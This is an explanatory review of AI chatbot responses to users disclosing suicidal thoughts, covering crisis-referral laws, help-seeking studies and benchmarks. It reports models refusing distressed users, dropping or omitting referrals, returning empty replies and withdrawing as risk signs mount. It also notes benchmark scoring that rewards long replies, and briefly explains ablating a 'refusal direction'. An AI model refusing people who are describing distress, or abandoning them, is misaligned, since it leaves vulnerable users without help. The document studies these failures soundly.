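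In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 responded as the company specified in 91% of 1,000 critical conversations. That score measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, not whether the rules help anyone. In March 2026 Partnership on AI held a workshop, hosted by OpenAI at its New York offices, for more than 50 people, including staff from AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal themselves. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own standards. They wanted shared tests, agreed best practices for before, during and after a crisis, and possibly an independent body to store sensitive conversations for research.

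### What the law requires

New York and California both legally require crisis referrals from companion chatbots, which are systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. The legal definitions are broad and may also cover some general assistants. The table summarises the two laws as enacted.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | November 2025 | January 2026 |
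| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services |
| Other safety duties | Make reasonable efforts to detect such messages | Have a published procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start, and at least every three hours of continued use | When a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also every three hours with a suggestion to take a break |
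| Who can enforce it | The state attorney general | People who suffer harm from a violation |

Both laws require a referral but leave its wording to the company. Either a banner with a phone number or a hard stop would probably be enough. Neither law requires the chatbot to listen, ask how immediate the danger is or keep its reply short, so a company could comply with both and still handle the student's message badly. The laws' requirements don't cover the homeowner or the daughter, because they are not suicidal.

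From July 2027, California also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. The reports will count how often chatbots give people a crisis line's number, but not how many people call it. If a company treats more referrals as evidence of better care, the requirement could encourage referrals that don't help.

Other countries may add different rules. In February 2026, China was considering rules on self-harm and violence meant to protect young users. Partnership on AI warns that legal duties in different places may contradict each other or lack evidence, but it doesn't name any.

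It is uncertain whether the duty to remind people that a chatbot is not human helps in a crisis. Whiteside strongly supports the reminder and wants the chatbot to repeat "I'm a machine" whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts. She argues that people can come to feel they have a real relationship with a chatbot, and that they need human connection to get through a crisis. A reminder might prompt the student to wake her flatmate.

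But many people turn to a chatbot because it isn't a person, and another reminder of that could make a lonely user feel that nobody is listening. A notice on a three-hour timer could also appear just as the student was about to say what was in her room. Whiteside cites no test of the reminder with suicidal users, so it is hard to know which effect is larger. Where the law requires the notice, a developer can still have the chatbot follow it with a useful question, such as who could sit with the student tonight.

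## From naming a crisis line to reaching one

A chatbot that gives the student a crisis line's number probably complies with the New York and California laws, and current chatbots nearly always give one. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. We know much less about how many real users then speak to anyone.

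### Where people drop out

To reach someone at the crisis line, the student has to notice the number, believe it is meant for someone like her, want to use it, get past any fear of what will follow, and call or text, and someone has to answer.

One study shows several of these steps in the same group of people. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) followed 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks and repeatedly asked how strongly they intended to kill themselves. Any answer above 1 out of 10 could trigger ResourceBot, a scripted tool that offered crisis services and responded to people's reasons for not using them. The table counts occasions rather than people, because most participants who opened the tool did so more than once.

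| Stage | Occasions |
|---|---|
| ResourceBot appeared | 221 |
| The participant opened it and responded | 192 |
| Confirmed being in distress | 122 |
| Asked for services to text (81) or call (19) | 100 |
| Felt somewhat or very likely to use one | 40 |
| Reported using one in the follow-up an hour later | 0 |

Hardly any participants missed the offer, and when asked afterwards why they hadn't used a service, they most often said they didn't think it would help (46% of follow-ups) or they had handled things on their own (42%). The 25 who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. Nearly all the callers Gould and colleagues interviewed said their call had helped, so the two groups must differ. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited people who were still having suicidal thoughts, which would leave out many people a crisis line had helped. Many of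 the 221 occasions were also not acute crises, though participants who reported stronger intent gave much the same answers.

Other people don't believe the service is for them. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them score as having severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Among the reluctant visitors the researchers sampled, the most common reason for not making contact was the belief that their problems weren't serious enough.

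Fear and guilt stop others from reaching out. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden anyone, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent worried that being hospitalized would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care. Most respondents (71.3%) were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so a chatbot that only tells them to seek professional help is recommending something they already have.

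### Asking what stands in the way

The best evidence that a short automated exchange can help comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019). The trial ran on Koko, an app whose users post about stressful situations and help one another see them differently. In 2017, software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

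Koko had already assigned users at random to one of two versions of the app. In one of them, people also had to say how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest could choose from a menu of reasons for holding back and read two or three sentences about each. Someone who feared the police, for example, learned that emergency visits follow fewer than 1% of calls. These were the commonest reasons, and people could choose more than one:

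| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| Just wanted to chat | 53.1% |
| Did not want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts too intense | 30.7% |
| Did not trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and 41% answered. Of those, 48.9% of the people given the extra exchange said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others. If nobody who didn't answer used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or 159 people against 130, and about 23 people would need the exchange for one more to use a service. The outcome is also self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko. Still, adding a few scripted sentences takes almost no effort.

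Van der Burgt and colleagues tried a similar idea with 1,222 visitors to the Dutch helpline's site who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of making contact. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from a help-seeker and from counsellors, and half read the helpline's usual advice. At the end, 33.1% of the tailored-message group followed a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the other group, a difference that was not significant. The tailored messages raised people's stated likelihood of making contact later by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

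The two trials may not conflict. In the Dutch trial both groups had to say what was holding them back, whereas in the Koko trial only one group did. Being asked that question might have produced much of the effect, by making people think about a decision they would otherwise have skipped. That would also fit the finding that Koko users who explored more reasons were no more likely to use a service. Alternatively, the messages may need time to take effect. The Dutch trial measured clicks immediately, while Koko asked users hours later.

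About a third of the Dutch participants who finished the trial followed the link, a striking share given that they had all started out reluctant and so few visitors normally reach the contact page. The trial ended with two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline, which made the next step very easy. The comparison is loose because people who volunteer for a study are probably more willing than most, and some who clicked may not have gone on to talk to anyone.

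There has been less work on social media. Ajmani and colleagues report that Mallory Dobias and co-workers offered a single self-help session to Tumblr users who searched for terms such as "suicide", and that it reduced self-hate. That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether anyone contacted a crisis service. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised test of a similar session because little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them automatically. Only three of the 24 studies that Spahn and colleagues reviewed dealt with messages sent to people identified as at risk online. The smallest had 116 participants and the largest 1,403.

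### When the person says no

Chatbots could ask about people's reasons much more flexibly than Koko's menu, but they rarely do. Nepal and colleagues ran conversations in which a scripted user turned down every referral, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. The researchers tested two versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case.

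Repeating the number and dropping the subject both seem wrong. If the student has refused the number because she fears the police, seeing it ten more times won't reassure her. If the chatbot drops the subject, it may become her only source of help. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped sooner tended to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). The chatbots asked what made outside help hard to get in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged it. Leaving out that question is one form of the recognition-action gap, in which a model recognises a crisis but omits a step that clinicians would want.

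A chatbot that stops naming services may still be addressing the danger. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after the user's refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked once the user had changed the subject. The test used the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. Every refusal also came from the same short script, whereas real people explain themselves or change their minds.

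Suppose the student says she doesn't want to call. The chatbot could ask, "What puts you off?" If she is afraid of the police, it could tell her that she can text instead and that crisis lines rarely send police, without promising that they never do. If she doesn't want to bother anyone, it could offer to help her write a one-line message to her flatmate. This applies the idea behind the Koko trial to open-ended conversation, where it hasn't been tested.

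### Warm handoffs

In a warm handoff, the helper connects the person directly to the next helper instead of leaving them to make contact alone. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Anand and Desai (2023), who found that warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety at a children's clinic with mental health staff on site. The study compared what happened in practice, so doctors may have made personal introductions more often for the families who seemed most willing. The next helper was also in the same building, which a chatbot can't offer.

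A larger platform can instead have its staff contact the person. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes* (2025) studied users of Spring Health, an American mental health service, who had reported suicidal thoughts in a screening questionnaire. Crisis contact was associated with faster access to care and 30% lower odds that suicidal thoughts would return. People who answer such a call may already be more willing to accept help, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the call. Clinicians working with the Sona chatbot also found it hard to reach people.

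Many people don't want a chatbot to hand them off to a human. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on whether the chatbot should immediately connect the person to a human, with 21.8% ranking this option first and 24.8% ranking it last.

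The researchers also scored each person's preference by comparing their rankings of the three responses that offered resources or a handoff with their rankings of the three that continued the conversation. A positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff. The score averaged 1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among people who had them, and 0.07 among people with at least two signs of risk. The people who may most need a handoff were the least keen on it, though they were close to neutral on average. A chatbot that asks first, and explains who will answer and what will happen, might persuade some of them.

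The other person doesn't have to be a professional. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot help by drafting a short request or letting the person rehearse it. The chatbot shouldn't assume that a particular friend or relative is safe to tell.

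Crisis lines would also need enough staff to take direct handoffs. In the interview by Frances, Whiteside argues that AI companies should help pay for this staffing at services such as 988. If the lines are understaffed, a chatbot might persuade the student to accept a connection and then leave her waiting in a queue.

### Features outside the reply

Some of these steps depend more on the app than on what the model writes.

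| Feature | What it makes easier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | Noticing the number, whatever the reply contains | Software has to detect the crisis |
| One-tap call or text button | Making contact | The person still has to want to |
| Local numbers | Reaching a service that works in the person's country | The app has to know the country |
| Trusted contact | Involving someone when the person won't ask | The person has to set it up beforehand |
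| Human review | Correcting the software's mistakes | It takes time and reduces privacy |

The Koko trial gives some idea of how well detection and review can work. In a test on posts labelled by trained people, Koko's software found 64% of the crises, so a banner that relied on it would have missed more than a third. Today's models probably do better. When the software was unsure, three moderators reviewed the post, which took 77 seconds on average. That is fast enough to be useful during a conversation, but a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would need far more moderators.

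ResourceBot's users asked for text services about four times as often as phone services, and Koko's users also reported using text lines more often than phone lines. A single button that opens a text conversation would therefore suit many people better than one that dials 988.

An app can also fail before the model replies. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes typing a suicidal message to Claude in early 2025 and receiving only a message-limit notice. The company has no good reason to let a usage limit block a crisis reply, which costs it very little.

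Little published evidence shows whether these features get more people to a human. The Dutch trial comes closest because it counted how many people used a direct link, but it didn't compare the link with a number they had to dial. The trusted-contact feature could be the most valuable one for people who won't ask for help, but only if they have named a contact.

### The dispute over the hard stop

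Supporters of the hard stop, where the chatbot gives only a crisis number, can point to the chatbot's limits. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, argues that someone who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. A chatbot that keeps talking could make the student feel looked after when nobody is assessing the risk or getting them into care.

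Chatbots also become less reliable in long conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged this. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation, assessed four chatbots with Stanford psychiatrists and rated them an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots responded better to explicit statements than to warning signs that emerged gradually. The models tested are now more than a year old, but a hard stop would avoid the problem in any model by keeping the conversation short.

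In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as other respondents, but they relied on it more and described more replies that could have facilitated harm. The survey can't show that the chatbots caused this reliance, because more distressed people may rely more on every source of support.

NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025. She had discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months but had not told her parents, her closest friend or her therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. The case is also a reason not to rely on referrals, because she had the number and a therapist but, as far as anyone knows, told neither the crisis line nor her therapist.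 We can't tell whether she would have told someone if the chatbot had refused to talk.

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that hard stops mainly protect developers from liability. It gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who describes her distress for the first time, receives a standard referral, feels dismissed and doesn't try again. The low uptake of crisis lines makes this concern serious. A hard stop works only if the person uses the number, and most people in these studies didn't. Of the 202 people whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 33 had no support except AI, and about 23 of those had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If the chatbot stopped talking to them and they didn't call, they would have no support.

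A chat can also go beyond giving a phone number and guide someone through making a crisis plan, which is similar to a safety plan. Gorka, Fuller and colleagues tested this with adolescents in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*. With only 51 participants in three groups, the trial was too small to show much about effectiveness, but it suggests that teenagers will do this kind of planning by typing. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reported that participants who made their plan by chat were more likely to use it than those who made one in person.

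The two sides disagree less about the first few minutes than this suggests. Most of the harms that supporters cite build up over long conversations or months of use, and a chatbot can refuse dangerous information without ending the conversation. Even Whiteside, who wants strict guardrails and opposes using chatbots as therapists, includes some immediate help in her sample reply. Hard stops also seem to have become less common. After a refusal, 14 of the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies. The greater risk with these models is that they will keep talking with the student but stop encouraging her to involve anyone else.

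Kaveladze and colleagues proposed an alternative in March 2026. They want chatbots to act like "community helpers", the teachers, religious leaders and others whom suicide prevention programmes train to notice a crisis and connect people to care. Such a chatbot would:

- ask directly about the level of risk and respond in proportion
- stay supportive before and during a referral
- look for a next step that the person finds feasible
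- offer some help itself, such as rehearsing a call to a crisis line
- be open about its limits and about privacy, and explain that trained people are more reliable

The proposal covers adults and older adolescents, with stricter rules for younger children. The chatbot would recommend emergency care when someone needed it, even if they objected. Kaveladze and colleagues admit that some cases are awkward. A companion chatbot that has played a zany alien for months shouldn't handle a crisis in that persona, but it can't easily switch to being a calm helper.

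Seven of the fourteen authors worked for Microsoft while the paper was in preparation, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells helper training. The paper suggests that governments might protect developers who follow agreed guidelines from liability, which would benefit Microsoft. That suggestion deserves more scepticism than the advice on conversation, which is close to what trained counsellors have done for decades. But nobody has shown that this approach works when a chatbot uses it.

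The dispute depends on whether a few more minutes with the chatbot make the student more or less likely to reach a person. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to different replies, all including the crisis line's number, and asking them some hours later whether they had talked to anyone. Koko ran much the same test in 2017. Until someone repeats it with a modern chatbot, the helper's approach seems better for the student, provided the chatbot keeps asking who else could be with her tonight.

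## How chatbots answer people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Most chatbots recognise that a person who discloses suicidal thoughts is in danger, reply kindly and avoid saying anything dangerous. They are less reliable at the practical steps that should follow, such as calming the person down or directing them to the right help. Researchers know this mostly from tests with invented users, since real crisis conversations are private.

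The most detailed of these tests, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), scored 25 language models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The team works at Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote all the messages from the fictional users. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis, grief and loneliness.

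### How a reply earns its score

Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things that a good reply to that person would do, which makes 6,901 items in total. A clinician gave every item a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance. Three language models act as judges. They read the chatbot's last reply and mark each item as met or not met, and the majority decides. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earned:

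score = (weights of the items met, added up) ÷ (weights of all the items, added up)

Here is an invented checklist for the student's opening message, with one possible set of marks.

| What the reply should do | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that she may be thinking about suicide | 15 | Yes |
| Acknowledge her pain without agreeing that things are hopeless | 12 | Yes |
| Give the number of a suitable crisis line | 18 | No |
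| Suggest something that could make the next hour easier | 10 | Yes |
| Avoid lecturing her | 5 | Yes |

The reply earns 15 + 12 + 10 + 5 = 42 of the 60 points, or 70%. If the items had equal weights, it would score 80%. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations, each run three times.

A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes, so some of the criteria for a good reply could come from the model rather than the clinicians. This is less of a concern because the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own. But every draft included one item for each of seven dimensions, which is why most checklists call for the chatbot to explain that it is not a clinician, whether or not the clinicians would have thought to include this.

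The judges seem to work well. On 75 conversations that three clinicians also marked, they agreed with the clinicians at 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. A majority of three judges is steadier than any one person, so the higher score doesn't mean that the software understands crises better than clinicians do.

### Better at restraint than at action

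Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, but they wrote those with the checklist in front of them, so the score shows that a reply can meet nearly every item, not that a therapist normally would. The median model met every item in only 2.3% of conversations, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 40.4%.

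The seven dimensions show where the points went missing.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lecturing or shaming | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offers suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explains that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

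(One sentence in the paper gives the median in the last row as 83.3%, which is a misprint.)

Models do best where they only have to avoid doing something. De-escalation is harder because it means offering a step that will reduce the person's distress. Several models scored above 85% on compassion and below 50% on de-escalation, so the student could easily get a warm reply that leaves her just as distressed. The best model's scores suggest that developers could fix much of this with current technology.

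The very low scores for disclaimers matter less, because clinicians gave those items only about 5% of the total weight. It is also uncertain whether reminding suicidal people that the chatbot is a machine helps them.

More worryingly, the models did no better when the danger was more immediate. They averaged 70.5% with people thinking about harming themselves, 70.0% with people planning it and 71.9% with people acting on it. A human helper would try hardest with the last group. Scores were lower in conversations with several messages (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%), but the longer conversations may have been more difficult.

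The three top-ranked models are all Meta's, and Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, so it is fair to ask whether the scoring favoured Meta's models. Rein and colleagues rescored all the models with three different judges, none made by Meta, and the same five models came top in the same order. This makes a biased judge unlikely, but it doesn't rule out other advantages, such as training on similar material.

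### What a missed step usually means

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources. This failure rate is called the recognition-action gap. Even Muse Spark 1.2 had a gap of 15.9%.

The 35.3% figure could be misread to mean that a third of suicidal users get no referral, especially alongside recent press coverage. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, said that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. To find out what the gap contained, Rein and colleagues randomly sampled 200 conversations from it and looked for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person.

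| What the chatbot offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the last reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| Nothing adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If 5.5% of the gap conversations included no route to help, they made up only about 2% of all conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. In the gap conversations, the chatbot usually offered something general where the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step.

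The scoring rule also makes the gap look bigger. It counts only the last reply, because that is the one the user is left with. In 25 of the 120 sampled conversations with several messages, the chatbot had suggested human help earlier but didn't repeat the suggestion in its last reply. A user can scroll up to a phone number she received two messages ago, so some of the replies scored as failures may be reasonable.

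The rest of the gap still matters, because general advice such as "please talk to a professional" does not help someone who already has a therapist.

### A stricter standard for referrals

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test from the mental health company Spring Health, is more demanding. One language model plays the user and another judges the conversation. The simulated user follows one of 100 personas, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. Conversations can run to 30 turns, and the simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes. It can also end the conversation, and many simulated users did so in apparent frustration, which a test with a fixed script can't show.

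The judge then works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failings. The questions cover five areas: whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI. The chatbot gets the top rating in an area only if the judge finds no failing in it. To get that rating for guiding the person to human care, the chatbot must give specific crisis resources, encourage professional help and human connection, address whatever stops the person from seeking help, and offer sound ways to cope.

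According to Rein and colleagues, Kate Bentley and co-workers used this test on ten general-purpose models in a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper. The models were best at detecting risk, and none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding people to human care. Because the tests measure different things, these scores can't be compared directly with the better results from other tests.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
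|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues, 17 chatbots | The first reply recommends outside help | 99.7% |
| Rein and colleagues, 25 models | Weighted share of the resource items in the last reply | Median 70.3% |
| Bentley and co-workers, 10 models | Best practice over a whole conversation | No model above 30 of 100 |

The tests also used different models and users, but the three results are compatible. Chatbots nearly always mention outside help, often miss the most suitable kind, and seldom do everything that clinicians want. The requirement to deal with whatever stands in the person's way could explain much of the low score in the last row. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked about the obstacle, and it is difficult for a chatbot to deal with an obstacle it never asks about.

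There is decent evidence that the automated judge applies the Spring Health standard as clinicians would. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. The study used an earlier version of the test with only ten personas, and the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed marks for realism.

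All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also has an interest in the test's success. In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), the company urges employers and policymakers to require the test. Anyone can inspect the code and the questions, which is some protection against bias, but agreement from clinicians outside the company would be better.

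### Longer replies earn more points

DistressBench's scoring does not penalise long replies, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a scoring item. Among replies to the same conversation, the correlation between score and length was 0.43. (Length was measured as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 100 to 200 words counts as much as going from 300 to 600.) When the same model answered the same conversation more than once, it tended to score higher on its longer replies, with a correlation of 0.26.

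Muse Spark 1.2 wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across the models. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, wrote the shortest, at 111 words. When Rein and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh, with 77.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra moved into first, with 80.7%.

Adjusting for length probably overcorrects, because some of the extra words give the person things they need, such as a crisis line's number or a safety plan. Length also doesn't explain the missing steps, since the recognition-action gap was 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% for the longest. Length correlated most strongly with compassion scores (0.40) and much less with resource scores (0.19), so most of the extra words seem to have expressed sympathy.

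The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot would serve the student best. A calm reader needs about three minutes to read a 747-word reply, which is more than three times as long as the longest alert in the START experiments. The better counsellors in Althoff and colleagues' study wrote about 16 words at a time. A counsellor can cover a whole checklist over twenty messages, but scoring only the last reply rewards a chatbot for covering everything at once. Training a model to do well on this test would probably make its replies longer.

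Belli and colleagues handle this better because their judge marks down chatbots that present resources in an overwhelming or hard-to-digest way. The chatbots they tested still wrote about 2.6 to 7 times as much per message as the simulated users. Long replies are also harder to judge. In Bentley and colleagues' practice rounds, clinicians agreed less about chatbots that gave longer, broader answers.

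### Why models leave steps out

A model might omit a step because it can't detect the step or because it doesn't treat the step as part of a good reply. To try to separate these explanations, Rein and colleagues tested 22 of the models. They showed each model its own reply and a clinician's reply that included the missing step, without labelling them, and asked which was the better message to send. In another condition, they named the missing step and asked which reply included it.

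The models could usually spot the step when told what to look for, and failures to spot it accounted for only 4.1% of the lost points. For 85.0%, the model could identify the reply that met the item but did not rate it as the better message. The models justified leaving the step out in 39.4% of their explanations about resources and 33.6% of those about de-escalation, compared with 5.3% of those about compassion.

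Some of this is a matter of style. Models preferred the fuller reply 34.0% of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10.4% when a clinician did. A model's explanation after the fact may also have little to do with why it wrote what it did. But the result suggests that many models have learned a different standard for a good crisis reply from the one clinicians hold. Rein and colleagues leave open which standard is right. The clinicians deserve more trust because they have seen what happens to people in a crisis, although a model may sometimes be right not to repeat a phone number.

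If the trouble is mainly the standard, clear instructions ought to help. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found that they do. The researchers gave eight models real social media posts by people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum where suicidal people support one another. Each model answered under four conditions:

- the post alone
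- the post with a label saying that it expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- the post with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write
- the post with both the label and the protocol

The label made models engage more with the person but did not reliably make their replies safer. The protocol reduced both refusals and risky replies. It gave the model instructions for acknowledging what the person had written, checking their immediate safety and helping them reach someone, with more urgent steps for people in crisis. Telling a model that a student is suicidal is apparently not enough without good instructions for how to respond.

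Most of the eight models were small or old, and another language model classified their replies as risky or not, using a list of 29 possible faults. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list, so the protocol may have given the models some of the criteria used to rate their replies. Even so, a protocol is easy to add, and any company that builds a service on somebody else's model could try one.

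Goel and colleagues summarise simulations in which Wei and co-workers found a similar mixture. The models wrote with empathy but assessed suicide risk inconsistently, missed hints, and suggested ways to cope that lacked key parts of a safety plan.

### Refusals

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse people who are only describing how they feel. When Goel and colleagues gave the models the posts alone, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 20.9 to 28.4% of them, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B declined 9.5 to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini declined 3.3 to 7.0%. The other five models almost never declined.

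The researchers then looked inside some of the models for the cause. As a model reads a message, it represents the message as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. They averaged these points for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and took the line from one average to the other as the "refusal direction". In Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B they removed this direction while the model was reading and answering a disclosure:

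h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the model's internal state, d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and h · d measures how far h points in that direction. The models refused less often afterwards, which suggests that they had been partly treating disclosures of suicidal thoughts as dangerous requests. But the new replies were riskier in several cases, so a developer who only stops a model from refusing may replace a cold refusal with an unsafe reply.

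### Silence

Rein and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%), a failure worse than a refusal. The rate varied widely.

| Situation | Empty replies |
|---|---|
| Escalating agitation | 34.2% |
| Distress after a reminder of trauma | 20.7% |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15.3% |
| Psychosis | 13.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.8% |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% |

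The empty replies came back in 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for real ones, and 46 conversations ended in an empty reply on all three attempts. Both facts suggest that a filter blocked messages before the model could answer. Rein and colleagues reached the model through an intermediary and couldn't tell whose filter it was, so people who use Anthropic's own app may never encounter it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

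The researchers conclude that the filter reacted to hostility instead of danger. The table supports this conclusion, but another result fits it less well. Across all the situations, people in the planning stage got an empty reply 17.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% for people who were only thinking about harm. Perhaps the filter was reacting to angry people who seemed to be planning something. Whatever the cause, an agitated person got nothing, not even the crisis number that a hard stop would have given. A test that treats every refusal as safe would have counted each empty reply as a success.

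Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall (71.6% against 69.4%), but only because it answered more often. On the conversations both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower (72.6% against 74.9%).

### Withdrawing as the signs add up

A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played invented clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a psychiatric hospital stay. The therapists rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a model with public training data and code, against the five-part standard that Santos and colleagues used.

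As the signs of risk added up, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk openly. A counsellor should do the opposite. The student might well take the change to mean that she had said too much.

It is less clear why this pattern occurs. Each message added a risk factor, so the conversation grew longer as the risk factors increased. The model might become less inviting in any long conversation, even one unrelated to suicide. The result also comes from a single model, released in April 2025.

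Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises* reports that only two of six commercial models from that period, Claude and Grok 3, consistently invited the person to keep talking. Such invitations have probably become more common since then, given that the chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested often offered to continue the conversation.

### Whether a higher score means a better reply

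The clinicians who assessed replies for Rein and colleagues also said whether they would send each one to the person. They agreed hardly better than chance on this question (about 0.05), but much more on single items, such as whether a reply gave a crisis line's number (0.64 on the same scale).

Clinicians marked replies they would send as meeting 66.5% of the checklist items, compared with 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. This suggests that the checklists capture something that clinicians value, but the eight-point difference is small. It would be unwise to treat a model that scores 76% as clearly better for the student than one that scores 72%.

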